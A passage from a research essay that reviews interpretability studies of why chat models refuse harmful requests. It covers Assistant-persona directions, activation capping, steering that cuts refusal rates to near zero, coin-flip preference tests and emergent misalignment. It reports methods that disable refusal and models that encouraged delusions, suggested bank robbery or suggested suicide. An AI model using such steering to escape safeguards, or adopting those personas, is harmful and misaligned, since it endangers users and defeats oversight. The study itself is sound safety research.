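The angel and the demon illustrate this variation. They are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. If moving away from the Assistant were enough to remove a model's safety, the two should have been about equally harmful.

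A made-up example shows how distance from the Assistant could still correlate with harm. Suppose characters near the Assistant give harmful answers 2% of the time. Among distant characters, the kind ones give them 5% of the time and the cruel ones 60%. If half the distant characters are kind and half are cruel, the group averages 32.5%, so distance appears dangerous. But the cruel characters give nearly all of the group's harmful answers, and moving from the Assistant to a kind character adds only three percentage points.

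Lu and colleagues interpret the results similarly, concluding that moving away from the Assistant allows a model to take on harmful traits. This conclusion fits the character account, as long as "character" means whoever is speaking and not only the Assistant. It also fits the persona-prompt experiments, in which ordinary professions hardly changed refusal rates.

Each role prompt changed the character's values as well as its distance from the Assistant, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of distance. To measure that effect, researchers would need characters with similar values at different distances, such as a kind consultant and a kind ghost.

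### Activation capping

Constantly steering a model towards the Assistant could make it worse at other tasks, so Lu and colleagues developed a method that intervenes only when the model has moved too far. Activation capping sets a minimum position along the Assistant Axis and raises any activation that falls below it:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

In this formula, h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum. The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along the axis.

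Suppose v is (0.8, 0.6) and the minimum is 5. An activation of (3, 1) has a position of 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3, which is 2 below the minimum. The method adds 2 × (0.8, 0.6), giving (4.6, 2.2), whose position is 5. An activation of (6, 4) has a position of 7.2, so the method leaves it unchanged.

Lu and colleagues set the minimum near the average position of the Assistant's responses. They applied it to every token in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and sixteen of Llama's 80, in the later part of each network. On the persona prompts, this cut harmful responses by nearly 60%, although Anthropic's summary puts the reduction at roughly 50%. Scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence did not fall, and a few improved slightly.

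When Lu and colleagues replayed the user messages from the troubling conversations with capping on, the models behaved better. Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and Llama recognized signs of serious distress. Since the user messages were the same, the change in activations must have caused the improvement.

The reduction was large but left many harmful answers. If a model answers 70% of the persona prompts harmfully, a 60% cut leaves 28%, far above the few percent these models gave when asked the same questions without a persona. Returning the model to the Assistant's usual position therefore did not restore the Assistant's usual safety. The persona prompt must also affect behavior in some other way, perhaps through the instructions themselves or the character's specific values. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a single direction probably does not capture everything about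 the Assistant.

The 60% reduction might be smaller on new persona prompts, because Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and minimum values and chose a setting for its results on these prompts. A minimum close to the Assistant's average will also adjust many of its ordinary responses, so the good scores on the other tests are important.

### Steering towards a compliant persona

The Assistant Axis is a broad measure of character. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) studied a narrower direction, for being compliant, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They concluded that the model's persona controls whether it expresses a refusal.

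To find the direction, the researchers gave each model eight system prompts telling it to answer fully and eight telling it to be evasive. They subtracted the average activation for the evasive prompts from the average for the others, then added the resulting direction at layer 20 while the model responded to 313 harmful requests. Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%.

In further runs, they kept this steering and also removed the compliant direction at one layer, as researchers do with the refusal direction. As a control, they removed a random direction instead. The table shows the results.

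| Intervention | Llama refuses | Llama answers harmfully | Llama does neither | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 69.0% |
| Steering at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% | 31.9% |
| Steering, direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 46.0% | 52.1% | 28.1% |
| Steering, direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 67.1% |
| Steering, direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% | 75.7% |
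| Steering, direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% | 38.3% |
| Steering, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% | 32.3% |

More than half of the steered Llama's outputs were neither refusals nor harmful answers. Zhong and Li call these "degenerate" and say they are typically incoherent or off topic. If most of them were incoherent, refusals would have fallen partly because steering damaged the model.

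But the label may exaggerate this damage. It covers every reply that contains no common refusal phrase and that the automatic judges don't consider harmful, so a coherent, harmless redirection would count as degenerate. Before any steering, 25.9% of Qwen's replies were in this category, and an ordinary chat model is unlikely to be incoherent that often. Both models also answered all 50 harmless test questions coherently while steered. The 56% probably includes some safe replies as well as broken ones, but the figures don't show how many of each.

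### Whether ordinary refusal needs the persona

Zhong and Li's best evidence is that removing the compliant direction brings refusals back. The most striking result, 96.8% in Llama, comes from removing it at layer 20, which is also where they added it. If v is the compliant direction scaled to length 1 and the steering adds αv, removal gives

(h + αv) − ⟨h + αv, v⟩ v = h − ⟨h, v⟩ v

The steering term αv disappears, whatever its strength. The model continues as if it had not been steered, except that it has also lost any component along v that it had originally. We should expect refusals to return under these conditions, so their return is weak evidence about how the persona normally affects refusal.

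With this direction removed at layer 20, Llama refused 96.8% of the requests, almost exactly as many as the untouched model. Qwen refused 67.1%, compared with 69.0%. Ordinary refusal therefore does not seem to rely on the model's position between compliant and evasive, at least at this layer, even though pushing hard along the direction can block refusal.

The failure at layer 18 is not informative either, because removing a direction there can't undo steering that happens two layers later. Layer 22 is a better test because two more layers have processed the steered activations by then. Removal there still restored Llama's refusals to 85.9%, which is 88% of the way from the steered rate back to the original one. At layer 24, removal restored only half of the loss in Llama and about a sixth in Qwen. Much of the steering's effect on refusal must therefore occur after layer 22, which supports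 Zhong and Li's view that the interference happens late in the network. The random direction had no such effect.

Zhong and Li also added the refusal direction to the steered model. Adding it at layer 22 raised Llama's refusal rate to 42.8%, and adding it at both layers 22 and 24 raised the rate to 65.5%. Adding it earlier, at layer 14, left the rate at 2.6%. They take this as further evidence that the compliant persona blocks refusal after the model has computed it.

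Adding the refusal direction early may have just broken the model's output, though. One automatic judge classified 98.1% of the resulting replies as unsafe, but another gave them an average harm score of less than 1%, and a third found almost no useful harmful information in them. Judges would be unlikely to disagree this much about clear, dangerous instructions. Zhong and Li acknowledge that the early addition could cause a separate kind of failure, and they base their main claim on the removal experiments instead.

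Another difficulty is that the compliant direction partly represents the difference between refusing and answering. Some of the evasive prompts explicitly told the model to refuse or withhold information, and one of the compliant prompts told it not to replace an answer with a refusal. Pushing a model along this direction should therefore reduce refusal, but it may not otherwise change the model's character.

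Zhong and Li reply that the compliant and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.180 in Llama and −0.279 in Qwen, where −1 would mean directly opposite. But even when the overlap is small, a strong enough push along the compliant direction can lower the refusal score a great deal, as in the earlier example of overlapping concepts.

Nearly perpendicular directions can also have similar effects on behavior. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal and other non-compliance, such as declining to give professional advice or pointing out missing information. Many pairs of directions had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost perpendicular. But steering along any of them made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often,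 in much the same proportions. The choice of direction mainly changed how the models worded their refusals. Low cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that two directions belong to separate mechanisms.

The same caution applies to the Assistant Axis. Zhong and Li computed their own version and found that the other two directions were not very similar to it. The compliant direction had a similarity of 0.100 with the axis in Llama and 0.127 in Qwen, and the refusal direction had −0.118 and −0.060. These values are larger in magnitude than most of those for random directions, but still small. Zhong and Li computed the axis from the model's responses and the other two directions from the last token of the prompt, which could have reduced the similarity.

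If the Assistant direction and the refusal direction really have low similarity, moving towards the Assistant is not the same as moving towards refusal. This would help explain why steering towards the Assistant in Lu and colleagues' experiments mostly produced harmless answers and only slightly more refusals. The character account can allow for this, because a careful assistant can be safe without refusing. But low similarity would count against the idea that the refusal direction is just the model's representation of being the Assistant.

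A fairer test of the character account would use a trait whose definition does not mention refusing. Zhong and Li extracted directions for eight such traits, including "evil" and "nurturing", and showed that they changed the tone of the replies as expected, but used only the compliant direction in their safety experiments. If steering towards "nurturing" raised refusals of harmful requests but not of harmless ones, and steering towards "evil" lowered them, there would be stronger evidence that the character controls refusal.

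### Features that belong to the Assistant

Instead of looking for one direction, researchers can break the activations down into many. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large collection of directions, only a few of which are active at a time:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here x is the activation, b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction, and fᵢ is how strongly that direction is active. Each direction with its strength is called a feature, and many features correspond to recognizable concepts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet and extracted up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

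One of these features seems to represent the assistant persona. When Templeton and colleagues pushed it strongly in the negative direction, Sonnet dropped the persona and responded more like a human. Well before Lu and colleagues' work, this suggested that changing the activations alone could remove the Assistant's usual manner. Templeton and colleagues demonstrated a change in how the model spoke but did not measure how often it refused.

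In another experiment, the researchers set a feature related to hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum normal strength. Sonnet alternated between making racist statements and condemning itself for them. This shows that steering a model strongly towards harmful text doesn't always remove every sign of the Assistant's values, though such extreme steering is weak evidence of how the model normally behaves.

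In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare the Assistant with other speakers in Gemma 3 4B. They collected 42,500 short responses in three settings: the model answered as itself, played one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog named Poppy), or wrote a story with characters of its own. They used mostly messages that expressed strong emotions, because they expected these to bring out differences between the speakers.

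Steering with a small number of features produced Assistant-like behavior, such as offering help, comforting the user or mentioning being an AI. Features for the Assistant's behavioral traits were active in 82% of the Assistant's responses on average and 57% of the role-played ones, but in no more than about 2% of the stories. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of responses from the Assistant and each of the four characters. A feature for being artificial was active in at least 47% of responses from each character, including the dog.

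Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The features for the Assistant's traits and identity were active in 74% of its responses as the Assistant, 56% of those in character, and almost none of the stories.

These results support the idea that a model playing a character is still partly the Assistant. They could explain why giving a model an ordinary profession barely affects its refusals, and why a role-played character can fade back into the Assistant in a long conversation. But comforting someone and offering to help also suit a kind teacher or a friendly dog, so some of these features may represent general behavior that the Assistant shares. The feature for being artificial is better evidence of a connection with the Assistant. All four characters were harmless, and a model playing a cruel one might keep fewer of these features.

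The task may partly explain the difference from stories. A role-played character talks to the user, whereas a character in a story talks to other characters and has no reason to ask whether the user needs help. The role token before the response was the same in all three settings, so that token alone does not activate these features.

Danilov and colleagues also identified features for what they call Immersive Simulation Mode, a state in which the model writes from inside a character instead of describing one from outside. One such feature in Gemma was active in all the stories and in 45% to 100% of each role-played character's responses, but in only 4.3% of the Assistant's. When they suppressed it, the model sounded more like an assistant trying to portray a character.

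The Assistant sometimes entered this state without being asked for a story or a role, most often when users expressed stress toward it or about themselves. In a small test with ten-turn conversations, Gemma entered the state immediately when the user was emotional, while Llama took about four turns. Neither entered it in neutral conversations. Danilov and colleagues link this to the drift that Lu and colleagues observed in therapy-like conversations.

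Their study's conversations with Llama provide a little evidence about refusals, although the study did not set out to test them. In three of the twelve emotional conversations, Llama kept repeating safety refusals even though its feature for immersion was active. If that feature does mark a move away from the Assistant's usual manner, the model can keep some of its safety after the move.

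## Safety preferences in text the assistant does not speak

A chat model that plays a vampire, or that researchers have steered away from the Assistant persona, still answers in the assistant's turn, so the Assistant may only be doing an impression. A sharper test uses text the Assistant doesn't speak, such as an anonymous document or the user's message. Developers normally leave the user's tokens out of the training loss, so post-training doesn't directly reward safe predictions of them. If safety is limited to the Assistant's speech, or to the tokens that introduce it, it should disappear when the model predicts someone else's words. Any safety that remains must come from a change that affects more than the Assistant's speech.

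### Documents without a conversation

Outside a conversation, chat models mostly write like base models. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a one-line request for a poem about cats, without any chat formatting, the model treated the line as text inside a programmer's notebook file, a reasonable guess about where such a line might appear. It filled in the rest of the file instead of writing a poem.

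Extremely dangerous content was an exception. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of an unformatted document on making a weapon, the model changed the subject every time and never added another instruction. They report that chat models in general strongly resist writing certain kinds of extremely harmful text, even outside the Assistant's turn.

The behavior looks more like a filter on everything the model writes than like the Assistant speaking or a simple prediction of the most plausible next line. Someone writing such a document would be unlikely to change the subject, and the Assistant would normally decline and say why. Both the whole-model account and the looser operating-system view allow for such a filter. However, Marks and colleagues describe only one document and don't compare the chat model with its base model. The base model might also have continued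 the document badly if its training data contained little material of this kind.

### A coin flip in the user's turn

Marks and colleagues did make that comparison in another experiment. They wrote a message in which a user describes two tasks to an AI and says a coin flip will decide which one the AI should do. The message breaks off just before the user reports the result, so the next word is the user's. Nothing in the text makes either result more likely.

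In the paper's example, heads leads to a probability puzzle about dice and tails leads to a request for help with a mass poisoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. If we count only those two words, the harmless task had a probability of 0.88 / 0.89, or about 99%.

Fifty versions of the coin flip paired five tasks that the Assistant especially likes with five that it especially dislikes, swapping which task went with heads. The chat model generally gave the preferred outcome a much higher probability, while its base model usually gave each outcome about 50%. Both models read the same text, so the difference must come from post-training.

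All five disliked tasks were harmful, though, so the model could be avoiding any word that leads towards harm, rather than following the Assistant's preferences in general. A coin flip between two harmless tasks, one of which the Assistant likes much more, would help separate these explanations.

### The replication in open models

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) repeated the test on open models with tighter controls. A model might favor the word "heads", or whichever task comes first, for reasons unrelated to harm. Nguyen therefore paired each of ten harmless tasks with each of ten harmful ones and wrote each of the 100 pairs in four versions, varying the order of the tasks and whether heads or tails led to the harmless one, for a total of 400 items.

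For each item, Nguyen took the model's probabilities for the two results and rescaled them to add up to 1:

q = p(heads) / [p(heads) + p(tails)]

The probability of the harmless task, P(harmless), is q if heads leads to it and 1 − q if tails does. The bias is the average over all items of

P(harmless) − P(harmful) = 2 · P(harmless) − 1

A fair coin gives a bias of 0, and a coin that always lands on the harmless task gives a bias of 1.

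Suppose heads leads to the harmless task, and a model gives heads a probability of 0.72 and tails 0.18. Then q is 0.8 and the item's bias is 0.6. When tails leads to the harmless task instead, the model gives heads 0.36 and tails 0.54. Now q is 0.4, P(harmless) is 0.6 and the bias is 0.2. The average bias is 0.4, so the harmless task gets 70% on average. The model also slightly favors "heads", with an average q of 0.6, but this raises the bias in one version and lowers it equally in the other, so it doesn't affect the average bias.

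Nguyen tested thirteen pairs of base and chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The base models showed almost no bias, except for a mild one in the largest Qwen. Most of the chat models favored the harmless task, and the largest did so by almost the same margin as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The bias generally grew with size within each family, and it was smaller in Llama models than in Qwen models of similar size. The chat version of Gemma 3 4B slightly favored the harmful task, although larger Gemma models strongly favored the harmless one. This reversal is reproducible, but Nguyen has no explanation for it.

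The chat models received the items both as plain text and inside an unfinished user turn in their own chat template. The template did not consistently strengthen the bias, so its special tokens can't be the cause. This result counts against the format account, which predicts no trained safety in a position that training left out, especially without the trained tokens. But even the plain text was clearly a message to an AI, so the Assistant was still present as the listener.

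### Comparing the coin with the Assistant's own choices

If the bias comes from the Assistant's preferences, it should be largest for the pairs where those preferences are strongest. To test this, Nguyen showed six chat models the same pairs and asked them directly which task they would prefer to perform. Because the models favored the harmless task in all 1,200 comparisons, Nguyen measured the strength of each preference by the log-odds of the two answers. The last column below gives the correlation between this strength and the coin-flip bias across the 100 pairs.

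| Chat model | Coin-flip bias | Average probability of the harmless task | Correlation with stated preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.08 | 54% | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.24 | 62% | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +0.66 | 83% | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +0.58 | 79% | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.26 | 63% | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.58 | 79% | 0.47 |

The strength of the stated preference correlated positively with the bias in every model. The correlation was 0.46 when Nguyen pooled the models, so the strength of the preference accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the bias. The bias grows unevenly with model size. In the table, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model has a larger bias than the 32-billion-parameter one.

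The correlation fits the idea that the Assistant's preference carries over into the user's turn, but the severity of the tasks could also produce it. Help with a mass poisoning is worse than advice on using a stolen credit card, so a model that avoids words leading to worse content would show a larger bias on the poisoning task, and the Assistant would also object to that task more strongly. With only ten harmful tasks, it is hard to separate the two explanations. Comparing tasks that people rate as equally harmful, but that the Assistant dislikes to different degrees, would be more informative.

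### When the bias appears in training

Most of the plain-text bias develops after a model has learned to behave as an assistant. Nguyen tested successive versions of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, an ordinary chat model from Ai2. In plain text, the base model had a bias of about +0.10, and supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to behave as an assistant, hardly changed that. DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, then raised the bias to about +0.40. Reinforcement learning didn't change the plain-text bias but raised the bias inside the chat template further.

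In Labunets's study of a smaller OLMo model, supervised fine-tuning alone made the model refuse nearly all harmful prompts. If the same is true of the larger model, it learned to refuse harmful requests before it acquired the bias in the user's turn.

OLMo 3 32B Think went through the same kinds of training but stayed near its base model's level at every stage. Yet it often responded safely in its developers' own tests. So a model can learn to respond safely much of the time as the Assistant without clearly preferring harmless outcomes in the user's turn, as the character and format accounts would predict.

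Nguyen attributes the difference between the two models to their preference data. The pairs for Instruct compare chat replies, which teaches the model how an assistant should behave, while those for Think compare a strong reasoner with a weak one, which mainly teaches the model to reason well. The Think data did include safety prompts, but both replies in a pair might be refusals, and choosing the better-reasoned one would teach the model little about avoiding harm. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one model of each kind, and the two differ in other ways.

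Nguyen also used the logit lens to track how the bias develops inside the network. This method applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations, showing what the model would predict if it stopped there. The OLMo base model already had some bias toward the harmless task, which reached +0.31 about nine-tenths of the way through the network before the last layers reduced it to +0.10. Supervised fine-tuning removed most of this hidden bias. After DPO, the bias peaked at about +0.60, and most of it remained in the output.

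### The effect of training on harmful advice

Further fine-tuning can weaken or reverse the bias. Nguyen tested chat models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports, or risky financial advice. Such narrow training can make a model malicious more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. The user messages in the training data were harmless requests, and only the assistant's replies were bad.

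In Llama 3.1 8B, training on sports lowered the bias to −0.14 and training on finance lowered it to −0.17, so the model favored the harmful task. Training on medical advice left it at −0.01, effectively zero. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the sports and finance training lowered the bias from +0.62 to about +0.11 without reversing it. Qwen 2.5 32B changed least. Llama's bias moved less than Qwen 14B's, but it reversed because it started much closer to zero.

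These results help rule out the simple explanation that post-training had taught the models what real users tend to ask for. The Assistant's behavior had changed in the new training examples, but the examples gave no evidence that users prefer harmful tasks. Training on them still changed the prediction in the user's turn.

Nguyen's second argument against this alternative is that safety training contains many malicious requests, so a model that learned about users from it should expect more harm, not less. This argument is less convincing, because safety prompts are a small part of post-training, and a model could learn from the rest that most users want harmless help.

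Some fine-tuned versions of Qwen 14B had adapters (small sets of added weights) that could change the activations along only one direction. These adapters still cut the bias by about half, to +0.28 for sports and +0.30 for finance. The larger adapters differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much of the bias depends on one direction.

### Recognition of self-written text

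Another trait of chat models spreads beyond the assistant's turn at the same stage of training. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin and Lindsey (2026) studied whether models react differently to text they wrote themselves. They mainly measured the entropy of each model's predictions as it read, which is low when the model is confident about the next token.

In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 70B read its own and four other models' answers to the same 20 prompts. The answers appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or without a template. In all three formats, the chat model was more confident when reading its own answers, and the difference was largest in the assistant's turn. Its base model showed no such difference. Llama's answers might have been easier to predict in general, so Asvin and Lindsey tested all five models on one another's text. Each was most confident when reading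 its own. Across models of different sizes, the effect was essentially absent at 2 billion parameters and largest at around 70 billion.

They then followed a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model through its training. The base model did not react differently to its own text. After supervised fine-tuning, the model was more confident about its own text than about other models' text in the assistant's turn, but less confident in the other two formats. After DPO, it was more confident about its own text in all three formats, and reinforcement learning widened the difference. Recognition was thus tied to the assistant's turn at first and later became independent of it.

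*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in models' ability to detect changes to their own activations. The researchers added the direction for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Gemma 3 27B sometimes detected the change even when the question went to the "user" or the text had no roles, though less often than in the normal format. In OLMo 3.1 32B, this ability first appeared after DPO.

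Macar and colleagues also tested which part of DPO produced the ability. Training on the preferred replies alone did not, but training that contrasted them with rejected replies did. Each type of data they tried produced it to some extent on its own, so the comparison mattered more to this ability than the topic did. The coin-flip bias seems to need more than this comparison, because OLMo 3 Think also went through DPO and didn't acquire it.

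Asvin and Lindsey suggest that DPO may generalize further because it rewards preferred replies rather than accurate prediction. Nguyen points out that the timing is similar in all three studies. All three followed OLMo models, however, so the agreement may partly reflect how one developer trains its models. Self-recognition and noticing an injected concept show that something a model learns while speaking as the Assistant can also appear outside that role, though neither is a form of safety.

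### What the model prepares while reading

Training can lead a model to represent the Assistant's reaction during the user's turn. The reply depends on how the network has processed the user's words, so training on the reply also changes that processing, even though it doesn't reward predicting those words.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, observed this kind of preparation directly. Their method estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later. In one test, a user reported taking a painkiller and feeling better. Before the user had finished the message, a chat model's activations pointed to words like "safe" if the dose was normal and "dangerous" if it was an overdose. The base model's activations pointed to words like "pain" and "feels" for both doses.

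This suggests that the coin-flip bias could be a side effect of preparing a reply. If the network is already computing how the Assistant would judge the two tasks, that judgment may affect the next word even though the word belongs to the user. Nobody has tested this explanation. One test would be to remove the Assistant's judgment from the activations and check whether the two outcomes become equally likely.

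### Persona leakage or a changed predictor

Nguyen leaves open two readings of the bias. One is persona leakage, in which the network still predicts text neutrally but the Assistant's traits affect how it portrays other speakers. The other is that post-training has put preferences into the predictor itself, so the character and the network are no longer separate. janus, who wrote "Simulators", has described Claude 3 Opus in the second way.

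Marks and colleagues add a third possibility, that the model has learned to expect stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would like. In such a story, a coin would tend to land on the harmless task. This would be hard to distinguish from a changed predictor, because both would affect the events in a text as well as the Assistant's speech.

Nguyen proposes distinguishing leakage from a changed predictor by testing models trained to have other distinct, coherent characters. Suppose one character loves writing poems and dislikes arithmetic, and a user's coin flip decides which of the two it does. If the coin tends to land on the poem, the bias has changed to match the new character's preferences.

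But training a new character also changes the weights, so it could put the new preferences into the predictor as well. Changing the character with a prompt would avoid this problem. If a system message described the assistant as ruthless and the coin then favored the harmful task, the bias would depend on who the model expects to answer. If the coin still favored the harmless task, a lasting change to the predictor would be a more likely explanation. Another useful test would remove the Assistant from the scene, for example by having two strangers in a story flip the coin. Nguyen has not yet tested whether the bias remains in that case.

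Related evidence from prompts slightly favors leakage. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B's activations that predicted which of two tasks the model would choose as the Assistant. Along this direction, harmful tasks scored 4.5 points lower than harmless ones for the Assistant, but 1.2 points higher when a prompt gave the model an evil persona. Steering along the direction also controlled the choices of other personas.

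Different characters therefore seem to share some machinery for preferences, but the preferences themselves depend on who is speaking. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of the shared underlying preference that one might expect if a single agent were behind all the personas. This is evidence against a strong, fixed preference in the predictor. But these personas made their choices in the assistant's turn, so the results don't show which character's preferences would affect a user's coin flip.

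Chat models also keep the Assistant's manner when they play users. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that better assistants make less realistic users because they are too clear and cooperative. When the researchers trained models specifically to write users' messages, starting from a base model worked better than starting from a chat model.

In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a direction for the user's role that pointed away from most of the assistant traits they tested, such as being cooperative. When they steered Qwen 3.5 9B along this direction, the share of conversations in which it predicted that the user would give up rose from 48% to 67%. However, playing a user on request is different from predicting one, and the Assistant could again be imitating a user. These studies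 also concern style and cooperation, not safety.

### Why a preference is not a refusal

The coin flip measures only a small choice between two words, both harmless in themselves. A model can give the harmless task an 80% chance and still continue harmful instructions already started in a user's message. To find out whether a model is safe in the user's turn, researchers also have to look at what it writes there.

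An informal test in the essay *what would it mean if assistants are privileged* suggests that this kind of safety can be weak. When a user's message opened with the beginning of some dangerous instructions, Qwen 3 32B continued it much more readily than it would have as the Assistant. The model sometimes added a disclaimer in the user's voice, saying that the interest was only theoretical, but the essay describes this as a small effect. The Assistant's style of reasoning, with phrases like "Okay" and "Hmm", spread into the user's message more clearly than its safety did.

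Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal to continue the weapon document looks much stronger, but the two tests used different models, formats and kinds of harm. The essay predicts that commercial models will show more of the Assistant's traits when writing in other voices, because they get heavier post-training. This is possible, but the evidence so far can't separate the effect of post-training from the other differences between the tests.

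Gemma 4 31B hardly wrote as a user. It either repeated one word endlessly or started writing as the Assistant without marking a new turn. A model that did this after a dangerous opening might produce nothing harmful, but that wouldn't show that its safety extends to other speakers, because it would have either failed to continue the user's message or gone back to speaking as the Assistant.

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, had eleven open models continue a conversation as the user. When the models always chose the most likely token, most of them rarely wrote a real follow-up to the assistant's answer, and often repeated the original question or continued the answer under the user's label. With random sampling, the share of real follow-ups from Qwen3.5 27B on math problems rose from zero to 22%. A chat model's most likely user message may therefore be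 a poor guide to the users it can represent.

The coin flip largely avoids this difficulty because the message needs only one more word. In Nguyen's tests, "heads" and "tails" together typically received about 91% of the probability, and never less than 56%. The models were therefore mostly predicting a result, even if they would have written a poor message from scratch.

No study has yet measured both behaviors in the same models. Researchers could measure the coin-flip bias in OLMo 3.1 before and after DPO, then have both versions continue harmful and harmless messages in the user's turn. If the version with the larger bias also stopped writing dangerous content but still continued the harmless messages normally, the preference would be part of a broader kind of safety. If it continued both kinds of message as readily as the other version, the bias would be real but would offer little protection.

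## Training experiments that change the character or the refusals

Prompts and steering change a model's character only while they are in use, but training can change it permanently or for a long time, even with data that contain no harmful requests. If safety is a trait of the Assistant, training that makes the Assistant kinder or crueler should change how the model handles dangerous requests. If safety is a response to the chat format, the character in the training data should matter much less than whether the data contain refusals.

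### Behavior attached to a name

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a description alone can give a named assistant a behavior. They trained base models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German, and Albatross, which answers incorrectly. They then tested the models with prompts that included a chatbot's name and a question, but not a description of its behavior.

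Repeating each description 300 times in the same words had no clear effect. After training on 300 different wordings of each, the largest GPT-3 model behaved correctly in 17% of tests, averaged over the seven chatbots, up from 2% before training. Larger models did better. Even the smallest model could learn to recall the descriptions, but the models had more trouble acting on them. A model might therefore be able to state its safety rules without following them.

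Models sometimes showed the behavior even when the prompt identified a chatbot by its company instead of its name. Berglund and colleagues also trained models on statements about which company made each chatbot, then asked how that company's assistant would reply. The best model was right only 9% of the time overall, but with one prompt the GPT-3 models answered in German in most of the tests for Pangolin's company. To do this, they had to combine the fact that the company made Pangolin with the fact that Pangolin answers in German. The character account predicts this kind of inference, though a habit of answering in German is much simpler than a habit of avoiding harm.

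Reinforcement learning then made the behavior less dependent on the character's name. The training gave a smaller model, LLaMA 7B, up to 1 point for a positive film review and 10 points for writing in German. A version already trained on the descriptions of Pangolin soon answered in German 88% of the time, while a version without them never found the larger reward. Afterwards, the first version also tended to answer in German under other chatbots' names. This spread to other names fits the whole-model account, but the format account could also explain it, because the prompts for the other chatbots were similar.

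### How bad advice produces a bad character

In emergent misalignment, a change of character spreads much further. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect after training on incorrect advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect.

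According to the persona selection model, bad advice in the training data is evidence that the Assistant is malicious. Marks and colleagues support this with inoculation prompting, in which the user's message explicitly asks for the insecure code. The language model is trained on the same replies but does not become broadly malicious. An honest programmer would also write insecure code on request, so the replies are now only weak evidence about the Assistant's character.

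A less psychological explanation for this result is that a chat model may already be likely to write insecure code when a user asks for it, in which case the loss starts low and training changes the weights less. Comparing the two kinds of training after they have changed the weights by the same amount would help distinguish between these explanations.

Wang and colleagues looked for the character in GPT-4o's activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from base-training text and found the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the model was trained on bad advice. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each feature to see which made it malicious. Ten features had the strongest effects, and the strongest of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is normally most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original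 GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

The base model therefore seems to have learned about such characters from its training text, and training on bad advice makes the chat model draw on them. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for incorrect answers, its reasoning sometimes explicitly mentioned a "bad boy persona", whereas the original model's reasoning often mentioned that it was ChatGPT.

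"Toxic persona" may be too simple a name for the whole change, because the misaligned models seem to mix several characters and styles of writing. Several of the other nine features track sarcasm or satire. Steering with the toxic feature produced more illegal suggestions but did not increase factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce errors.

### Misalignment without refusal training

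Emergent misalignment does not seem to work by breaking down refusals, since it also occurs in a model that never learned to refuse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a "helpful-only" GPT-4o on bad advice. Its developers had removed refusals from its post-training data and rewarded it for answering every request. Before the fine-tuning, 7% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, mostly because of a few specific failures, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and it was not malicious in general. Afterward, it was misaligned at rates similar to those of the ordinary GPT-4o given the same training.

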